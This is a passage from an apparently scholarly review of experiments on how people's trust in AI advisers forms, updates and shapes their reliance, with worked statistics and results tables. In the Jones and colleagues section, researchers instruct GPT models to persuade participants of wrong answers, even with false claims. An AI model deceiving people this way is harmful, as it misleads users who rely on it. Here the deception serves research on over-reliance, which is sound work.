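*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found a much stronger relationship. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant. Lay people with a university degree answered two-option science questions, and medical doctors chose among four possible diagnoses for a fictional patient. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted the AI to help them.

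Two groups of 30 lay people and one group of 20 doctors took part. One lay group's AI stated its confidence accurately and was right 71% of the time, while the other's was overconfident and right 64% of the time. The doctors' AI stated its confidence accurately. Srinivasan and Thomason took the cases in which a participant initially disagreed with the AI, grouped them by the trust rating from the previous problem, and calculated the switch rate at each level of trust. The correlation between trust and switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three groups.

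Doctors also over-relied more when their trust was high and under-relied more when it was low. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason describe very high or low trust as a cognitive bias that makes it harder for people to evaluate advice. But the same pattern would appear if trust simply made doctors readier to switch to the AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong, so these results do not show that extreme trust made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

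Asking participants to rate their trust after every problem does not seem to have changed how they used the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason found similar switch rates (48.6% and 49.9%) and over-reliance rates (34.8% and 37.2%) among participants who rated their trust and those who did not.

### How 0.9 and 0.15 can both be right

The correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 are between level of trust and the whole group's average behaviour at that level. Averaging removes most of the variation in individual decisions, so the relationship looks much stronger than it is for any one decision.

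Suppose the chance of switching is 30% when trust is 0 and rises by four percentage points with each level, reaching 70% when trust is 10. If all eleven levels are equally common, the averages lie on a straight line, and trust correlates perfectly with the switch rate. But in a single decision a person either switches (1) or does not (0). The variance of trust is 10, the variance of the decisions is 0.25, and their covariance is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4. The correlation between trust and single decisions is therefore

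r = 0.4 / √(10 × 0.25) ≈ 0.25

and trust accounts for only about 6% of the variance. Someone who used the trust ratings to guess whether people would switch would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% from tossing a coin.

A correlation between averages also shows how closely the points follow a line, but not how steep the line is. If the chance of switching rose evenly with trust from 49% to 51%, the averages would still correlate perfectly, though trust would make almost no difference. The doctors' percentages are more informative because they show the size of the difference. If each comparison had equal numbers of decisions on both sides, trust would have correlated with single decisions at about 0.24 for wrong diagnoses and 0.28 for correct ones. Effects of that size have important consequences for patients, but they leave most of the variation in decisions unexplained.

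Averaging explains only part of the gap between the two sets of results, because the studies in Patton's review also average each person's decisions. If the people in the example differed only in their trust, each kept the same trust throughout, and each disagreed with the AI 12 times, their trust would correlate with their personal switch rates at about 0.67, far above 0.15. So people must also differ in other ways that affect reliance, such as self-confidence, or in how they use the trust scale.

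Differences in how people use the rating scale can be enough to hide a relationship between trust and reliance. For example, a cautious person's trust ratings might vary between 2 and 4, and a generous person's between 7 and 9. If each switches to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements when their own trust is lowest and in 60% when it is highest, trust predicts reliance within each person. But both switch half the time on average, so comparing the two people shows no relationship.

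Pooling can also mislead in the other direction. One person might always rate their trust at 3 and switch 40% of the time, while another always rates it at 8 and switches 70% of the time. In the pooled data, higher trust goes with more switching, although neither person's switching varied with their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that people with generally low trust account for more of the low-trust cases. Their correlations therefore mix differences between people with changes within a person, and don't show how much each contributes.

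The studies also differ in design. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants rated their trust just before each decision, whereas many researchers use a questionnaire at the end. The participants also learned the right answer after each decision, so they could compare the AI's record with their own. Being able to make that comparison is one of the conditions under which Hoff and Bashir expect trust and reliance to be more closely related.

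### Explanations and pauses timed to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason next tested whether an assistant could reduce bad decisions by responding to its user's trust. Some participants saw a short explanation in favour of the assistant's answer only when their trust was below 5, some saw one on every problem, and some never saw one. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written these explanations in advance, making a convincing case for every option, including the wrong ones.

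At moments of low trust, the timed explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%, compared with no explanations. The combined rate of under-reliance and over-reliance also fell, by 9% to 38%, so any increase in over-reliance was smaller than the drop in under-reliance, even though the explanations were as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones.

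When trust was above 8, the assistant instead gave a reason why its own answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Combining the two kinds of explanation worked better overall than using either alone. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced over-reliance, without giving them any new information. But when trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did little good. (The AI was doing no extra thinking.)

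The combined approach also worked with a real language model, Meta's small LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. Explanations timed to users' trust reduced under-reliance at low trust from 65% to 44% and over-reliance at high trust from 56% to 42%. However, this method requires an estimate of the user's trust, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it well from the record of right and wrong answers. Their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings.

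These results suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on how much a person trusts the AI. In two of the three groups, showing supporting explanations on every problem reduced errors when trust was low, but not across all problems combined. A person who is about to dismiss an answer may read the case for it carefully, while one who already accepts it may take the explanation as reassurance.

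Yet the effect of an explanation cannot depend on trust alone. When trust was low, participants in the timed condition saw the same kind of explanation as participants who always had explanations. Among lay people whose AI stated its confidence accurately, timed explanations reduced under-reliance at those moments, but constant explanations increased it. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw explanations on every problem saw many misleading ones and stopped trusting them. An explanation may also get more attention because it is rare. To separate rarity from timing, researchers could show another group just as many explanations at random moments, which this experiment did not do.

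A further weakness is that the groups compared at low trust may not have been alike. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to conditions, but the explanations could then affect how much people trusted the AI, and therefore which people and problems counted as low-trust. Results calculated person by person showed similar trends, but most of those comparisons at low or high trust included fewer than ten people.

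### What unrandomised trust cannot show

Srinivasan and Thomason's main experiment rules out some alternatives to the idea that trust affects switching. Participants rated their trust before making the decision, so the decision cannot have caused the rating. The researchers also fixed the AI's answers and stated confidence in advance, so a participant's high trust could not have led the AI to give better advice. That possibility is often hard to rule out in ordinary use.

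But they did not assign people to high or low trust, and whatever changed a person's trust may also have changed their behaviour in a way that did not depend on trust. Suppose a doctor rejects the AI's diagnosis and then learns that it was right. She now trusts the AI more and is less sure of herself. If she accepts its next diagnosis, it may be only because she is less confident in her own judgement. Her trust rating would still have predicted the decision, because the same event changed both.

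Lasting differences between people cause the same problem. Lay people who know little science may trust the AI more, and may also switch answers more often because their first answers are guesses. Participants rated their confidence in each first answer, so one could compare decisions that the same person made with equal confidence but different levels of trust. The published correlations do not rule out this explanation because they are based on decisions grouped only by trust.

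The timed explanations and pauses also do not show whether trust causes reliance. They show what happens when an assistant gives people more information or time at moments chosen based on their trust, but the researchers did not set out to change that trust. A ten-second pause could reduce over-reliance among people with high trust even if something else, such as haste, had made them accept wrong answers.

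A better test would randomly vary something that raises or lowers trust, then give everyone identical advice. For instance, half the participants could see the AI succeed on the first ten problems and half could see it fail, then both groups could get the same 20 problems with the same AI answers. If the first group switched to the AI's answers more often, the early record would be the cause. To attribute the difference to trust, researchers would also have to show that the record had not affected switching by changing participants' self-confidence, perhaps by keeping participants from learning how well they themselves did on the early problems.

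## Experiments on how trust changes with experience

A questionnaire at the end of an experiment measures a person's final trust but not how it changed along the way. Someone who finishes with trust at 70 out of 100 may have started at 40 and gained trust with each success, or started at 95 and lost trust after one failure. Some researchers therefore ask people to rate their trust after every piece of advice, which lets them track what Hoff and Bashir call dynamic learned trust. Repeated advice also lets researchers run a stronger test of cause and effect by assigning an adviser's early record at random.

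### A formula for updating trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine its shape. Here α is the weight of a person's favourable evidence about the system, and β is the weight of the unfavourable evidence. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

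trust = α / (α + β)

α increases by wₛ after each success, and β increases by w_f after each failure. The starting values, α₀ and β₀, represent what the person believed before using the system. Guo and Yang estimate α₀, β₀, wₛ and w_f separately for each person.

In one illustration they set wₛ at 20 and w_f at 50. With invented starting values of 60 and 40, three successes and one failure give:

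| | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| First success | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Second success | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Third success | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Failure | 120 | 90 | 57% |

The three successes add 15 percentage points and the failure removes 18, so this person trusts the system less than at the start, although it was right three times out of four. If the failure had lowered trust only as much as one success raised it, trust would have ended at 67%.

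Each success adds less trust than the one before because the person already has more evidence. The same applies to failures. After 30 successes, trust under the formula is 94%, and a failure reduces it by only about 6 points. In Lee and Moray's older time-series model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, a given fault reduces trust by the same amount whenever it occurs.

In the long run, predicted trust settles at

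r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f)

where r is the system's reliability. With weights of 20 and 50, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 78%. If we read trust as the share of answers a person expects to be right, someone who gives failures extra weight will therefore always trust the system less than it deserves, however long they use it.

Guo and Yang tested the formula on 39 people who had each spent 100 trials looking for threats with the help of four simulated drones. The formula used each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 for Lee and Moray's model. Most participants gave more weight to failures than to successes. The formula fit some people poorly, including four who reported almost no trust throughout and others whose trust swung up and down without settling.

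The formula also implies, questionably, that the order of successes and failures makes no difference to the final level of trust. If the failure in the example had come first, trust would have dropped to 40% and then climbed to the same 57%. That conflicts with Lee and See's report that early unreliability has a lasting effect. Guo and Yang assume that a system's ability stays constant, so the formula may fail when a developer updates an assistant. They also assume that people find out immediately whether the system was right.

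### Do failures count for more than successes?

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how single successes and failures of an automated aid affect trust in it. They showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each, then had them write about famous people for four minutes to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, participants saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. The aid then recommended one of the two, and participants gave a final answer, learned whether it was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

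| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's own answers were the same, wrong advice changed trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as right advice. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern in experiments with only one or two failures. Yang and her co-authors found that it persists when failures are common.

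People could show this difference without giving failures too much weight. Someone who trusts an aid at 70% already expects it to succeed, so they learn little from a success. When the Beta formula weights successes and failures equally, a failure changes trust α/β times as much as a success, or 2.3 times as much when trust is 70%. Average trust was about 70% at the end of the experiment, so most of the difference could be due to failures being more surprising.

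Better evidence that failures weigh more than successes is that trust ended below the aid's reliability, at 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If trust had settled by then, the Beta formula would match these averages with each failure counting 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success. This also assumes that people used the trust scale to report the percentage of answers they expected to be right, but its endpoints were labelled only "I don't trust it at all" and "I trust it completely".

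Yang and colleagues interpret two other differences as signs of bias. People lost more trust when they gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice than when they ignored the wrong advice (−5.0 against −3.7). They also gained more trust when the aid was right and their own first answer was wrong than when both were right (+1.9 against +1.2). The second difference seems reasonable if trust is an expectation of help, as Lee and See define it, because correcting a mistake helps more than confirming a right answer. The first may not reflect bias either, because people probably followed wrong advice when they trusted the aid more, and so had more trust to lose.

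Hoff and Bashir claim that people's general tendency to trust machines matters most before they use a system. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, this tendency still predicted trust after 40 rounds of feedback. People who scored ten points higher on it reported about 4.5 points more trust on average. Its influence may have been greater at the start, but Yang and colleagues did not report how strong it was then.

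### Expectations and unchanged beliefs

If surprise drives changes in trust, the same failure should reduce trust more when a person expected success. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) supports this view with a large online experiment on spotting deepfakes, which are images or recordings faked with AI. Advice from an AI improved detection equally whether people received it while deciding or after making a first judgement. In the study's computational model, people's trust changed depending on how good they expected the AI to be, and affected how willing they were to agree with it.

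A formula in which trust changes smoothly can still misrepresent how individuals behave. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. After each trial, they learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely they thought it was to be right in future. In 67% of trials, the reported belief did not change.

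On average, beliefs moved only about half as far as they should have under a Bayesian formula that gives successes and failures equal weight. When Biswas and colleagues counted only the reports that changed, beliefs moved 95% as far as they should have. The low average may therefore come from people who usually keep their belief and occasionally revise it by a sensible amount, rather than from everyone learning slowly. The 95% probably overstates how well people update, since it leaves out every time they should have changed their belief and did not. People may also have made small changes to their beliefs that they didn't bother to enter on the 100-point scale. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person had expected, which again suggests that surprise matters.

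People can learn when to trust a system, as well as how much. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw moving dots and an AI's judgement of which colour was more common, along with the AI's stated confidence. They had to say whether the AI was right, and found out the answer after each of 50 trials. The two colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

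With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When the AI was right more often at lower confidence, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of that group never really learned the pattern. The task was unusually easy to learn, because someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. An ordinary assistant's confidence is unlikely to separate its right answers from its wrong ones so cleanly.

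Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a rule in which each outcome changes both a person's baseline trust and their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. The size of the change depends on how much the outcome differed from what the person expected, which is called the prediction error. The rule allows different learning rates for successes and failures, and they found that people learned most from whichever prediction errors were more informative. If that is right, failures don't have a fixed extra weight, and a formula fitted to one system may not work for another.

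### Advisers with good and bad records

These experiments show that experience changes trust, but they don't show how a system's record affects reliance on its next answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually for a minute or two each, and answered them again.

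In the first three experiments, the researchers instructed the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
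|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: 140 adults, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: 123 adults, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments differed only in whether students learned the right answers. Students who got feedback relied more on the adviser that had always been right than on the one that had always been wrong, but without feedback the adviser's record made no difference. Jones and colleagues had run these experiments at different times, so in the third they randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, and found the same pattern. The difference between 48% and 38% without feedback could easily be chance.

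Students' answers to the fifth question were easier to influence in the first two experiments than in the third. In the first two, the question was one of those students had been least sure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%. In the third, it was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The 67% and 21% are therefore the shares of students who gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. Feedback protected students from an adviser with a bad record but left them vulnerable when an adviser with a perfect record first made a mistake.

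Jones and colleagues assigned the adviser's record at random, so the record must have caused the difference in reliance, but it could have done so by changing students' self-confidence instead of their trust. This is less likely because every student's first answers to the four earlier questions were half right and half wrong. But students also learned whether their revised answers were right, and those with a good adviser would have got more of these right. This might have made them more confident in their own judgement, which should have made them less willing to switch and so reduced the record's effect.

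In the third experiment, another 217 students got a bare message stating the adviser's answer instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed a message from an adviser that had always been right, compared with 6% for an adviser that had always been wrong. Fewer students followed these messages than followed advice given in conversation, but a good record still increased reliance. Learning that the adviser's answers tended to be right seems to have been enough, without any rapport. Expecting an adviser to be right is still close to trusting it in Lee and See's sense.

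### Trust that starts high

Reliance was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary of an unfamiliar adviser and to defer to it once it proved reliable. In the first experiment, when the adviser disagreed with the student, the half-right adviser persuaded the student in 77% of first conversations and 54% of fourth conversations. The always-wrong adviser's success rate fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, without feedback, there was no clear change over the first four conversations.

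A perfect record had a less certain effect. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the AI advisers had any record, they persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them, counting both groups together. In the last conversation, the always-right adviser persuaded 90%, but the difference could be due to chance. The 83% may be inflated because the AI was more often arguing for a right answer in the first conversation. A fairer comparison, which Jones and colleagues had not planned in advance, shows an increase from 74% to 90%. A good record may therefore increase reliance, but reliance did not have much room to rise.

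The fourth experiment also replaced some AI advisers with people and used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. Across all five conversations, including those in which adviser and participant agreed from the start, participants with an AI adviser ended up with its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for those with a human adviser. Jones and colleagues recruited the participants online in the United States and did not tell them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly.

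This does not show that people prefer machines as such. The AI wrote messages about four times as long and used mathematics far more often. The human advisers had no special knowledge of the subjects, and they made false statements in 35% of conversations even when arguing for the right answer. That could also be why a good record helped the human advisers so little, since participants may have learned that an adviser had been right but still found the explanation unconvincing.

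Comparing "helpful" with "unhelpful" advisers can hide how informative their advice is. On two-option questions, the answer chosen by an adviser that is right half the time provides no information, while an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because a person can choose the other option. Yet in the first experiment, 61% of students followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times. This may be partly because they had only four conversations to learn from and little confidence in their own answers, but Li and Steyvers's participants also had trouble learning to reverse a signal.

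Jones and colleagues' experiments have other limits. Each participant had only five conversations, all in one session, while people may use the same assistant for years. The questions were puzzles with little personal importance, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers. The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, and the fourth had no group without feedback. The finding that the record makes no difference without feedback therefore comes only from students. Jones and colleagues also told the advisers to persuade, even with false claims, and an assistant that makes honest mistakes might be less convincing.

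### When people don't learn the right answer

Without feedback, people can still judge a system by how often it agrees with them. How well this works depends on how much they know. If a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability r, and their mistakes on two-option questions are unrelated, they agree with probability

a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − r)

If a person is right 70% of the time, raising the adviser's accuracy from 50% to 100% raises how often the two agree from 50% to only 70%. The person therefore sees a 20-point change when the adviser's accuracy has changed by 50 points. Someone who is only guessing agrees with the adviser half the time regardless of the adviser's accuracy, so they can't learn how accurate it is from how often they agree.

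This could explain why trust stayed flat in the experiment by Holland and colleagues, although the aid's accuracy steadily rose for one group and fell for the other. People's final accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, but they had no good way of noticing. Their confidence in their own ability also stayed at about 80% throughout. Holland and colleagues suspect that people lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance, and that providing it would change both trust and reliance. They had adapted an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and others, in which trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving.

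Jones and colleagues also prevented students from judging the adviser by how often it agreed with them. In the first four conversations, students had initially been right on two questions and wrong on two, and the adviser agreed with them on two regardless of its record. This makes the comparison fair, but it may make people seem worse at judging advisers without feedback than they are. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung, in which people learned to tell good human advisers from bad ones without being told the answers. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's study, people estimated the dates of historical events, and someone who knew only roughly when an event took place could still recognize an adviser's ignorance from a wildly wrong date.

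The students had some ability to recognise bad arguments. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. But students who had resisted the always-wrong adviser did not become more sceptical of it later. An error can reduce trust in a system only if the person recognises it as the system's error, and Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

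People's stated views of an adviser can also change while their behaviour stays the same. In the second experiment, students judged that the always-right adviser was wrong less often than the other two, but relied on all three equally. Holland and colleagues found the reverse, with reliance shifting slightly while trust stayed the same. When people get no feedback, neither their trust ratings nor their behaviour reliably shows that the other has adapted to the system's quality.

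Even with feedback, people may misjudge why a system failed. In the first experiment, students with the always-wrong adviser gave nearly the same rating to two explanations: that it had made mistakes, and that someone had told it to mislead them. The difference matters because people can watch for mistakes on subjects where an adviser has made them before, but an adviser told to mislead them may be accurate until deceiving them matters.

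Many real tasks provide poor feedback. A programmer may see an assistant's code fail within seconds, but someone who follows its advice on savings or diet may wait years for a result, and someone whose job application fails will rarely know whether the advice was to blame. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, where agreement with their own judgement is the weakest evidence that an answer is right.

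A user can get feedback on an assistant's accuracy by asking it questions and checking its answers against another source. This works only if the test questions resemble the ones the user needs help with. Otherwise, a good result could raise the user's trust on tasks the test did not cover.

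## Experiments that change what the system shows or how it speaks

Developers can make an assistant display its confidence, explain its answers, cite sources, express doubt or flatter the user without making it more accurate. Experiments on these features test whether trust can change when the quality of the advice does not. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, call trust unwarranted if it comes from a feature that has no effect on reliability, such as a human-like appearance. But some displays carry real information about individual answers and could help people tell right advice from wrong.

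A display helps people tell right advice from wrong when it widens the gap between the share of right advice they accept and the share of wrong advice they accept. If it raises both shares equally, it has only increased reliance.

### Stated confidence

Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time and labels each answer "high confidence" or "low confidence". If it puts the high label on 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, its high-confidence answers are right 88% of the time and its low-confidence answers 14% of the time. A user can learn a lot from these labels. If it instead puts the high label on 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, the figures are 73% and 61%. Someone who gets half the questions right on her own should then follow the assistant whatever the label, so the labels don't help her decide whether to follow it.

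Much of the later work builds on a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which people predicted strangers' incomes with the help of a model. According to Papantonis and Belle, showing the model's confidence did more for trust than explaining its predictions. However, the experiment measured trust by how often people agreed with the model or switched to its prediction, and both measure reliance. Papantonis and Belle also cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others, in which explanations did not further improve accuracy once people could see the model's confidence.

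Some claims in a language model's answer may be much less certain than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words.

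The shading raised agreement with right answers from 83% to 89% and with wrong ones from 52% to 57%. It therefore reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance by about the same amount, and the gap between the two agreement rates stayed at 31 percentage points. None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy or their final trust ratings.

The scores for each reasoning step, by contrast, led people to check less. They opened the links in the answer on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the scores, and also searched the web less. They may have felt that the answer had already been checked. Their accuracy hardly changed, so the extra checking by people who didn't see the scores does not seem to have helped much.

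Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident, and they did not select answers with informative confidence scores. Their experiment therefore tests the kind of scores a model readily produces, and better scores might have helped. Participants in Li and Steyvers's study did learn to use an AI's confidence when it was informative, but they found out the right answer after every trial.

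People also disagree about what a confidence score means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so she would not need to.

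Warren and colleagues then tested several confidence and source indicators on 5,151 people. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the user something to check, but it can also make an answer more convincing whether or not it is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers and showed them responses from a fictional assistant, Theta. Each response was right or wrong, came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and came with or without three links to sources.

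| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | +5 points |
| With both | 80% | 77% | +3 points |

The gap is negative in the first row because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The wrong answer was usually the more plausible one.

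Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta had misled them. The gap between agreement with right and wrong answers changed slightly, but the two increases did not differ significantly, so this is not good evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is also unclear whether the reasons persuaded people or just the length of the response, because answers without an explanation were only one sentence long.

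Some explanations did help people catch errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of those that had consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. But the result fits five earlier experiments that *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

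Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources and no explanation, people opened a link 28% of the time. If the whole 10-point drop in agreement came from the times they opened one, opening a link reduced agreement by about 36 points. A drop that large is plausible among people who have just read a page that contradicts the answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta for this reason.

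Other participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer seem more credible. This did little harm in the experiment, because the links were real and relevant. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users tend to trust answers with fabricated references until they check them. Sources can thus help people who read them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, while only raising trust among people who do not read them.

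Adding an explanation also undid most of the protection from sources. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 68% with sources alone to 77% with sources and an explanation, almost as high as with neither. Commercial assistants usually provide an explanation by default, so users rarely see sources alone, the most protective format in this experiment.

### Expressions of doubt

Language models tend to sound certain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) attributes this partly to developers training them on people's preferences, since people prefer answers that sound certain. Developers can make a model express doubt instead, but the wording matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...".

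In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared two ways of signalling doubt. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw plain advice, a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. A fourth group saw arguments for an answer but not the answer itself.

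The table shows how often people followed the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

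Highlighting did not clearly help people judge the advice. It reduced over-reliance by 18 points, but under-reliance rose by 14 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The highlighting group also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain-advice group did, even though the content was the same.

This may be because the highlighting marked words the model had given a low probability. A word in a correct statement can have a low probability because another would fit as well, such as "large" instead of "big", and a false statement can be made up of very predictable words. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how they had chosen the highlighted words.

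Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. This is surprising because the same reminder appeared with every piece of advice and didn't indicate which advice was wrong, so it could help only by prompting people to think harder. The improvement did not extend to the jars, and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons, so this one result may be due to chance. They also warn that people can learn to ignore a constant warning, as they do with frequent false alarms.

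Highlighted words lowered reliance in Bo and colleagues' experiment but raised agreement in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Bo and colleagues' participants had already answered and could treat the highlighting as a reason to keep their answer. People facing a medical question they could not answer may instead have been reassured that most of the words were unmarked. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

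### Making the user think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. An interface might withhold the AI's recommendation until the user has answered, or ask the user why the recommendation could be wrong. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose, and Buçinca and others applied it to AI advice in 2021. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that such steps reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations, but that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

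Bo and colleagues' implicit answers work in this way. On the logic questions, the implicit answers cut over-reliance from 56% to 37%. For the jars, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation, so people had to work out the recommended number themselves. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, people followed bad advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, and good advice 67% of the time instead of 91%. The gap between good and bad advice grew only from 6 points to 10. People mostly just used the advice less, perhaps because those who were content with their own estimate saw no reason to do the sum.

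Even the plain-advice group had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a forcing step. The experiment therefore shows only the effect of adding another such step, not the full effect of making people think first.

*AI Watchdog* reports that, in a study with 373 participants, three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who might seem to need them most. A forced step gives people an opportunity to think, but they may not take it, or may lack the knowledge to benefit. Timing may also matter, since Srinivasan and Thomason reduced over-reliance with a pause that appeared only when trust was very high.

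### Better reliance without more trust

A display can improve reliance without changing trust ratings. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one, and participants had to decide whether to accept the recommendation and whether the aid's information was accurate. Everyone saw how the aid had scored the vehicles. Half also saw how it had adjusted each score for hazards such as thunderstorms, which let them spot a missing hazard or a wrong adjustment.

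People who saw these details accepted a correct recommendation, and judged the aid's information correctly, 94% of the time, compared with 88% for people who didn't see them. They also made correct decisions about four and a half seconds faster. They were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations, though, so the details reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance.

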